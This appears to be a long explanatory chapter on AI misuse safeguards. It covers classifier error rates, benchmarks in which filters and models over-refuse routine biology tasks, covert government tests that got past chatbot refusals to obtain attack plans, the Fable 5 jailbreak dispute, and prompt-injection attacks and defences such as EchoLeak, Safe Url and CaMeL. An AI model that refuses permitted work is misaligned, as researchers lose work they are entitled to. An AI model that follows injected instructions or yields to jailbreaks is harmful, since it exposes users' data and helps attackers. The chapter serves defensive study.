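A classifier can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it blocks something. Suppose a product receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier blocks 99% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the rest. It blocks 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

The cause is that harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, a problem similar to that of the rare messages OpenAI's routing had to find. A single flag is therefore weak evidence that a user meant harm, and a vendor that suspended every flagged account would mostly suspend innocent people.

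Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The second row below repeats the example, and the other rows use invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low (flags 5% of harmless requests) | 100 | 0 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Low (0.5%) | 99 | 1 | about 5,000 | 2% |
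| High (0.05%) | 90 | 10 | about 500 | 15% |
| Very high (0.005%) | 60 | 40 | about 50 | 55% |

The right row depends on the subject. For instructions on making a nerve agent, a vendor may accept thousands of false positives to avoid one miss. For swearing, it would choose a row near the bottom. Only a better classifier or more information about the user reduces both false positives and misses.

A second stage makes a low threshold practical. In Anthropic's 2026 system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, or 55,000 requests in a million, and the full system flagged about 500. If 100 of the million were harmful and the system caught them all, a fifth of its flags would be correct. Anthropic has not published the share of requests that are harmful, so outsiders cannot calculate this proportion for the actual product.

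The arithmetic also treats each request as a separate event, but a determined attacker can reword a blocked request and try again. The vendor therefore needs to notice repeated flags from one account, which are much stronger evidence than a single flag. Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur needs reliable help with most of them. If an attacker had a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model of this kind, with the 60% taken from their most successful participant, but warn that real steps are neither independent nor equally hard.

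### Blocked research

An average refusal rate doesn't show which users get refused. If one request in a thousand concerned dangerous microbes, a classifier could block half of those requests and raise the overall rate by only 0.05 percentage points. A virologist might then find the product useless even though most users would never notice a change.

Two benchmarks from 2026 suggest that biologists face this problem. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents, each a different combination of model and scaffold, on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard in attached data. Each agent ran every task three times. The share of tasks refused by an agent or its filters ranged from 7% to 74% for the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for the hazardous ones. For nearly every agent, the refusal rate was higher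 on the routine tasks.

Most of the refusals came from filters that the vendors run outside the model. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, while the model itself declined 4%. The model could not decline tasks that the filter had already blocked, so the 4% probably understates how often it would decline on its own. The filters seem to have responded mainly to vocabulary. One routine task was to design molecules that bind to cobra toxin, as researchers do when they develop antivenom, and the word "toxin" alone could set off a filter. The hazardous tasks did not contain such words, and recognising their danger required analysing a file.

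The benchmark's design somewhat exaggerates this effect. The researchers, most of whom work at biotechnology companies with an interest in fewer refusals, chose routine tasks with alarming language and hazardous tasks without it. They also say the routine tasks are not perfectly safe and that a vendor could reasonably refuse some of them. The results are better evidence that filters respond to wording instead of danger than of how often they block ordinary biologists.

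Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, controlled the wording more tightly. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed in little except the protein, which came from a human (and was harmless), a serious pathogen, or an organism or toxin under special legal control. On the same prompts, 19 models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the time. Anthropic's products refused far more than most, and 99.8% of their outright refusals carried the same policy code. Rewriting the system prompt changed their refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other companies' models tested this way. The shared policy code and the small effect of the system prompt suggest that a fixed filter, rather than the model's own judgement, produced most of Anthropic's refusals.

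Systems that refused more prompts weren't necessarily better at telling risky prompts from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this ability with Youden's J, the share of risky prompts a system refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A system that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, and one that separates the two kinds perfectly scores 1. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky prompts. This company, too, works in biological research and would benefit from more permissive models.

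Better classifiers could correct some of these mistakes, but others come from ambiguous requests. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could send the same question, and analyzing the text can't tell them apart. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a service for verified scientists should apply a different standard from a consumer chatbot. This combines the classifier with account rules, so it depends on how well the vendor verifies its customers' identities.

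Classifiers can also miss harm that someone spreads over many innocent-looking steps. An exchange classifier can connect steps in the same conversation. If the steps are split across separate conversations or accounts, the classifier may be right to allow each exchange, and the vendor would have to look for a pattern across them.

### Covert tests by the US government

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, covertly tested how four finished products, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, respond to a user who keeps trying. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 16 October and released a month later, describes the tests. After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario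 and concealed which platform gave which result.

All four platforms initially denied requests, removed information or suspended accounts, depending on the platform. GAO got around these safeguards with methods it calls common, and each platform produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. Two were bombing plans with exact targets, dates and times, and two were plans to attack the grid that named specific substations. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the information in all four sufficient to plan and carry out an attack.

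The plans did contain mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, mentions misplaced roads in one case and high walls that would have hidden the targets in another. GAO also says that the information wasn't new and that the platforms contributed by assembling it within hours instead of weeks or months.

For a plan to reach the investigators, the model had to write it and every filter had to let it through, so training and external safeguards both failed. The results don't show whether training or the safeguards caused the early refusals, or which would be easier to repair. They also don't contradict the tests of Constitutional Classifiers, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. GAO asked about conventional explosives and the grid, and a classifier trained on one list of dangers offers little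 protection against dangers outside it.

GAO ran the experiment only once on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), so four successes out of four show that the safeguards could fail but not how often they do. The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content, but said it could not verify the findings. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. To check whether the newer safeguards work better, GAO would have to repeat the tests with enough attempts on each platform to estimate a success rate.

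## The recall of Claude Fable 5 and the filter that ended it

In June 2026, a widely used model was taken off the market for nearly three weeks because of one reported way around a classifier. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers that screened for dangerous work in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights with some of those safeguards lifted. At first, it was available only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software.

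Two months earlier, Anthropic had considered this class of model too dangerous for general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* mentions a test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write code that exploits an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Anthropic released Fable to everyone because it trusted the new safeguards, so a flaw in them mattered more than one in a weaker model's filters.

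### Fallback and the safety margin

When a classifier flagged a request to Fable, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the product showed the user a notice. Vendors call this a fallback. At launch, fallbacks covered cybersecurity, most questions about biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one). Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, though a biologist or security engineer would have seen many more.

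As with OpenAI's routing, a wrongly flagged user still gets an answer, so the vendor can flag more requests. But a fallback protects against misuse only if the second model is too weak to give dangerous help.

Anthropic initially handled requests about developing advanced language models differently. Fable still answered them, but the product limited how useful the answers were without telling the user. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users objected that they could no longer tell whether a weak answer had been deliberately limited. Willison reports that the company apologized and switched to a visible fallback.

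Anthropic also set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. The margin helps against jailbreaks. As a made-up example, suppose requests are scored from 0 (clearly safe) to 100 (clearly dangerous), real danger starts at 70, and a jailbreak makes any request look 20 points safer. If the classifier blocks everything from 70 up, the jailbreak lets through dangerous requests with true scores as high as 89. If it blocks everything from 40 up, the jailbreak only lets through requests with true scores below 60, which are still harmless. But users whose harmless requests score between 40 and 70 then get the weaker model.

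Besides adding the classifiers, Anthropic had trained Fable to decline dangerous requests, and those refusals are in the weights it shares with Mythos. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, released in September, refused malicious requests about as often as other recent Claude models when acting as a coding or computer-use agent. People can often talk a model out of such refusals. When a researcher did this with Fable 5, the company told SecurityWeek that the separate classifiers would still have stopped the most dangerous help. Anthropic also wrote that changes to the Claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with some weaknesses it found before launch, and that it was working on them in the training of future models.

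In tests before the launch, outside participants in a bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. One partner sent Fable single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. But Anthropic disclosed in its launch post that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of testing.

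### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called US officials about a report in which its researchers described getting past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the administration then demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

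An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. But a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. Another source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection.

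At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order placing both models under export controls. The order barred access by any foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The law firm Steptoe explains that US law treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m.

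On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

### A serious flaw or an ordinary request

The government's case rested on what the model could do without its filters. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, published his account on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had broken the guardrails separating Fable from the cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks argued that a way to operate what Anthropic itself had called a cyberweapon had to be serious, and added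 that the government wanted to lift the controls once the company fixed the flaw.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that people in the White House suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, which may have been another motive for the order. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

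Anthropic disputed how much the jailbreak had achieved. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said these flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that recalling models over findings like this across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

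Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty, appears to have been the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper, which Anthropic had sent her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security issues, but it produced patches when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the patches.

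Moussouris doesn't consider this a jailbreak, because defenders need a model to find a bug, fix it and check the fix. But a script that checks a patch has to try to trigger the bug, so it can also help an attacker. Amazon's concerns centred on these "proofs of concept", which security teams also write for ordinary defensive work, according to people familiar with the concerns cited in Axios's *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Techzine reported that more than a hundred security experts asked the government to withdraw the order, although Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories hadn't read the paper.

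Anthropic later gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It confirmed that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the company had not mentioned in its first statement. It also reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

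These comparisons are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique's limits. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, while the worry about Fable was that it could find flaws no other public model could. Settling that would require trying the same wording on code with much harder flaws. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos but describes no such test. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. On that view, it mattered little that weaker models could solve the same examples.

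The sides also disagreed about what would count as a fix. AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* summarises a WIRED report that officials wanted Fable to return only with guardrails nobody could bypass, and that the National Security Agency had concluded that the existing ones could be disabled. AInauten objects that this demands a mathematical guarantee from a probabilistic system. Anthropic compares jailbreaks to software vulnerabilities, which every program has, and thinks a fully resistant model is probably impossible. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* comments that this was well known before the launch. The government eventually lifted the controls without such a guarantee.

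### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic's repair was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8. In the few remaining cases, Anthropic says, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The company also reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

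The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles new techniques. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. The fallback may achieve very little for Amazon's examples, since Anthropic had just found that Opus 4.8 could solve them too. The filter is more useful for problems that Fable can solve and Opus 4.8 can't.

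The repair did not change the model's weights. Mythos 5, which uses the same weights without the cyber classifiers, still has the skills that the filter blocks in Fable. An external fix was a stopgap for the sycophantic GPT-4o because nobody wanted the behaviour, whereas Anthropic and its partners do want this capability, and the problem is who gets to use it. If Anthropic had trained the skill out of the shared weights, the defenders in Project Glasswing would have lost it along with any attackers. Moussouris argues that such training would make any model worse at fixing bugs, since finding a flaw is part of fixing it.

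Leaving the skill in the weights is risky because anyone who gets round the access rules gets all of it. This had already happened once, in April, when unauthorised people used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic tried a different approach with its later model, Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the company deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of the model's training, which limits the skill in the model itself. Opus 5 still has classifiers and a fallback, but it falls back less often than Fable 5.

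Moussouris objected to the filter as well as the ban. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Attackers can use foreign and openly available models that have no such filter. Her objection is strongest if those models are nearly as good as Fable, because the filter then mostly inconveniences defenders. If Fable is far better, the filter also denies attackers something they can't get elsewhere.

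### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The trouble in June arose partly because Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a more detailed list, in four categories, of what its cyber classifiers should block. It also published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

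| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow in principle, though the safety margin blocks a large fraction |
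| Benign use | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, with some false positives |

Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained belongs in the lower two rows, which supports Anthropic's description of it as routine defensive work. The exploit demonstration is harder to place there because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to get a provisional level. The last column of the table below applies the criteria to the published accounts of Amazon's finding. Anthropic has not published its own rating.

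| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output helps even experts do more than existing tools allow | None, if weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Several vulnerabilities, but one exploit |
| Ease of weaponization | The attacker needs little effort or skill with AI models | A simple request, then several manual steps |
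| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Easy, and public within days |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

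On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would rate CJS-0. An assessor may never lower the calculated level but may raise it, for instance when a jailbreak exploits a basic capability that would take a long time to patch. A government official could have used that exception in June, arguing that nobody can remove the ability to fix code. The scale alone would therefore not have settled the argument, but under it both sides would have needed to measure what the technique made possible beyond what other models could do, a measurement they lacked. Anthropic also promised to begin deploying preliminary defences immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class.

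### Narrower filters, up to Fable 5.2

Anthropic had launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, planning to narrow the filter later. On 7 August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced the first large reduction in the filter's scope. With advice from experts, Anthropic's staff had rewritten the classifier's rules to spell out harmless uses and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable to explain lab results or symptoms, but questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic made this change in about two months without changing Fable's weights.

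Anthropic changed the cyber filter with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) takes its figures from Anthropic's launch page and the system card, the safety document published with the model. The new safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives, and Fable could now look for vulnerabilities in source code. That seems to include reviewing code for security issues, which Fable had refused to do in Amazon's tests. Requests for exploits and penetration testing still went to Opus 4.8.

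Anthropic also published scores that show how much the filters reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult technical tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could explain some of the gap. But Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of the cyber safeguards intervened. paddo notes that the benchmark's subjects, such as physics simulation and formal proofs, have nothing to do with hacking.

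The fallback also had a weakness, which showed up in Anthropic's tests of attacks on agents. Anthropic ran these tests with the production safeguards on, so the weaker model answered many of the requests. In one series, 64% of requests went to a fallback model, and every successful attack came from one of its answers. None of Fable 5.1's own 2,826 answers led to a successful attack. In a test with agents that operate a computer, 21 of 29 successful attacks occurred on a fallback model. The comparison is somewhat skewed against the fallback models, because the classifiers send them the most suspicious requests. Still, Opus 4.8 was a sensible fallback when someone sought dangerous knowledge, because it can provide less of it, but a poor one for an agent under attack, because it is easier to manipulate.

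Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that they are again one model with different guardrails. The main change to access since June concerns Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for it through two recently expanded verification programmes. These programmes give some defenders a way past the filters that Moussouris criticised, provided that Anthropic can verify who they are.

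## Restricting what an agent can do with text it should not trust

Fable's filters mainly keep users from getting dangerous help. Prompt injection needs a different kind of protection because the user, like Dana, is the victim.

The weakness arises because the scaffold joins the system prompt, the user's request and everything the agent has read into one sequence of tokens, and the model processes all the tokens in the same way. Markers usually show where each part begins, and vendors train models to ignore commands in the parts that should only supply information, but a persuasive email can still have the effect of an instruction.

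### Why prompt injection may never be fully fixed

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a warning by David C, one of its technical directors. It compares prompt injection with an older problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent mechanism. David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf.

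The centre advises limiting the damage with ordinary code. One rule in its post came from an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. It says that while a model processes someone's text, it should have only the privileges that person would have. Dana's assistant would then have no access to the salary file while it read a stranger's email. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation can't accept the remaining risk.

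This argument shows that training can't guarantee the separation, but not how rare the failures could become. Some researchers are also trying to build a separation into the model. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes the ASIDE technique, which rotates the internal representation of every data token by a fixed amount so that the model can distinguish data from instructions. The application selects which text gets the rotation. Red Hat considers ASIDE promising but imperfect, and the model needs extra training to use it.

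Even rare failures matter when an attacker can keep trying. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. Their designers had originally reported almost no successful attacks against most of these defences, but had usually tested them with a fixed set of attacks or weak automated ones. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence and used much more computing power.

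| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or marking the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for each |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for the others |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, over 90% for the others |
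| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

Model-level fixes and external safeguards both failed. MetaSecAlign had reported that fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had done about as well. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 people together found successful attacks for every scenario. An automated search for attacks succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of those scenarios.

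These rates don't predict how often an attack on a current product would succeed. The benchmarks differed between defences, the researchers tested each defence alone, and some attacks used a detector's confidence scores, which a commercial service could hide. Gray Swan's test of Astra is a better guide to a recent model. Nasr and colleagues think detectors are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks. But their results are a good reason to distrust any defence whose only evidence is that known attacks rarely succeed against it.

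All 12 defences tried either to detect hostile text or to stop the model from following it. None limited what an agent could do after an injection had worked. Five of the researchers had also helped to design CaMeL, a system that does limit what an agent can do in that case.

### EchoLeak and the ways out of Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found a flaw, which it named EchoLeak, that let an attacker steal data through Copilot by sending the victim an email. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the email contained hidden instructions. When Copilot processed the email, it followed them, searched internal files and exposed what it found to the attacker, without the victim having to click anything.

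Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April, found further problems in May and had finished by the time Aim published its findings on 11 June. It said no customers had been affected. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't need to install anything. In its announcement, Microsoft mentioned additional "defense-in-depth measures" but did not specify them.

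Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, attributes the flaw to a combination he calls the lethal trifecta. The system had access to private data, read text that an attacker could write, and could send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so a vendor can prevent the theft by removing any one.

Microsoft (2025) explained its approach in July, without naming EchoLeak. It assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to ensure that they do no harm. Some of its defences, such as its injection detector, are probabilistic, meaning that they make an attack less likely to work. It also uses deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack can't work, whatever the model does. These include blocks on known ways of leaking data. For example, an injection can make an assistant include an image in its answer, with private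 data hidden in the image's web address. When the user's browser requests the image, it sends the data to the attacker. Microsoft blocked that route after an outside researcher reported a flaw of this kind, and it later blocked certain untrusted links too. Administrators can also stop Copilot from accessing sensitive files. In Outlook, Copilot can write an email, but the user has to approve and send it.

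A deterministic block covers only the route it was built for. In June 2026 Microsoft patched SearchLeak, another Copilot flaw, which The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes as a combination of prompt injection and two ordinary web vulnerabilities. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records another patch in August, for a flaw that also let attackers steal data through a specially written link. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that a lasting fix would require redesigning agents so they stop using trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

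### Sources, sinks and OpenAI's link check

A more systematic method, which security engineers call source-sink analysis, is to list every source and sink in the system, then put a check between them. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an incoming email. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message or opening a link. In Dana's case, the stranger's email is the source and the forwarding tool is the sink.

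OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (11 March 2026) explains why the company doesn't rely on input filters. In 2025, outside researchers had reported an attack on ChatGPT that looked like a routine office email about a restructuring and claimed that the assistant had authority to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance service. When a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a process for new employees, the attack worked 50% of the time. OpenAI says that filters usually miss messages like this, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie and the filter often lacks the context it needs.

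In most cases OpenAI knows of, such attacks fail because the model's safety training makes it refuse. A safeguard called Safe Url is meant to catch the rest. It detects when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party through a web address. It either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

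OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the check relies on an index of public web addresses, built by a crawler without access to anyone's conversations. The agent can open a link on its own only if the software finds that exact address in the index. Suppose an injection makes Dana's assistant put her salary figures into a web address. The crawler is very unlikely to have seen that address, so the assistant can't open it without her approval.

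OpenAI considered allowing only well-known websites, but many of these redirect visitors elsewhere, and a short list would produce so many warnings that people would start clicking through them. Checking exact addresses against a public index also produces false positives, because a private link to a shared document is missing from the index, just as an address containing a stolen salary figure would be, since neither is public.

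Safe Url does nothing about data that leaves by email or through other tools, so each of those routes needs its own check. Neither post reports how many attacks the training stops or how many Safe Url catches. OpenAI doesn't say which protections were active when the 2025 attack worked half the time, so that figure can't be used to measure the model alone.

### How CaMeL sends a report

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies checks to every tool an agent uses. Suppose Dana tells her agent to "send the report to the address in the meeting notes", and people outside her firm can edit the notes. An ordinary agent would read the notes and then decide what to do, so a command in the notes could change its decision.

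In CaMeL, a planning model sees Dana's request and a description of the tools, but never the notes. It writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted version of Python, roughly like this:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("Which address should get the report?", notes)
report  = read_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It opens the notes and passes them to a second model, the reader, which has no tools and can only return an answer. If someone has written "also forward the salary file" in the notes, the reader can't forward the file, and the program has no step that forwards it.

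Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) credits CaMeL's designers with finding a flaw in the division. Text in the notes can still make the reader return the attacker's address, and the program will then send the report there, even though the plan is unchanged.

CaMeL therefore attaches tags to every value. The tags record where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Because the reader took the address from the notes, the interpreter tags it as untrusted too. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool call and the tags and returns "allow" or "deny". A sensible policy for Dana would allow an address that she typed herself or that is in her contacts. The assistant would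 show her any other address and ask before sending the email.

| What an attacker adds to the notes | Ordinary agent | Two models without tags | CaMeL with a policy on recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order to forward the salary file | May obey | Has no step for it | Has no step for it |
| A false address for the report | May send the report there | May send the report there | Asks Dana first |
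| A false sales figure that Dana later asks about | May repeat it | May repeat it | May repeat it |

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses computer-checked proofs to compare the two-model designs on a similar task, in which an agent with access to private notes replies to an email. An injection gets the notes into the reply when the design lacks tags. Adding tags prevents this leak, but the agent then never answers the email, whatever the reader produces. The proof covers a single plan.

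Splitting the work between models can also protect privacy. The reader's job is easier than the planner's, so a small model on Dana's own computer might be able to do it, in which case the company that runs the planning model would never see her notes.

### CaMeL's results

AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, has 97 harmless tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel, and versions of them that contain attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's published code to run on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw, a rival defence from the same paper, completed 59. The adaptation may have caused CaMeL to fail some tasks, and the researchers had an interest in their own system doing better.

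Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, including Ilia Shumailov, who also worked on CaMeL, tested newer models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, with one directing the others, and ran 949 attacks on each model.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
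| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Stronger models tended to lose less performance with CaMeL, but not always. GPT-4.1 completed about half as many tasks with CaMeL as without it, while GPT-5.5's success rate fell by 13 percentage points. Fable's scores are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark resembles a security test. Excluding those tasks, its success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. On a second benchmark, about maintaining industrial equipment, GPT-5.5 fell from 87.5% to 82.1% and Fable from 88.4% to 67.0%.

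GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the table without CaMeL, but this doesn't show that the strongest models can do without it. The attacks were fixed in advance, and Nasr and colleagues showed that this kind of test is misleading. Peters-Gill and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune. CaMeL's main advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on the model resisting, so it should hold up better than training against an attack that nobody has tried yet.

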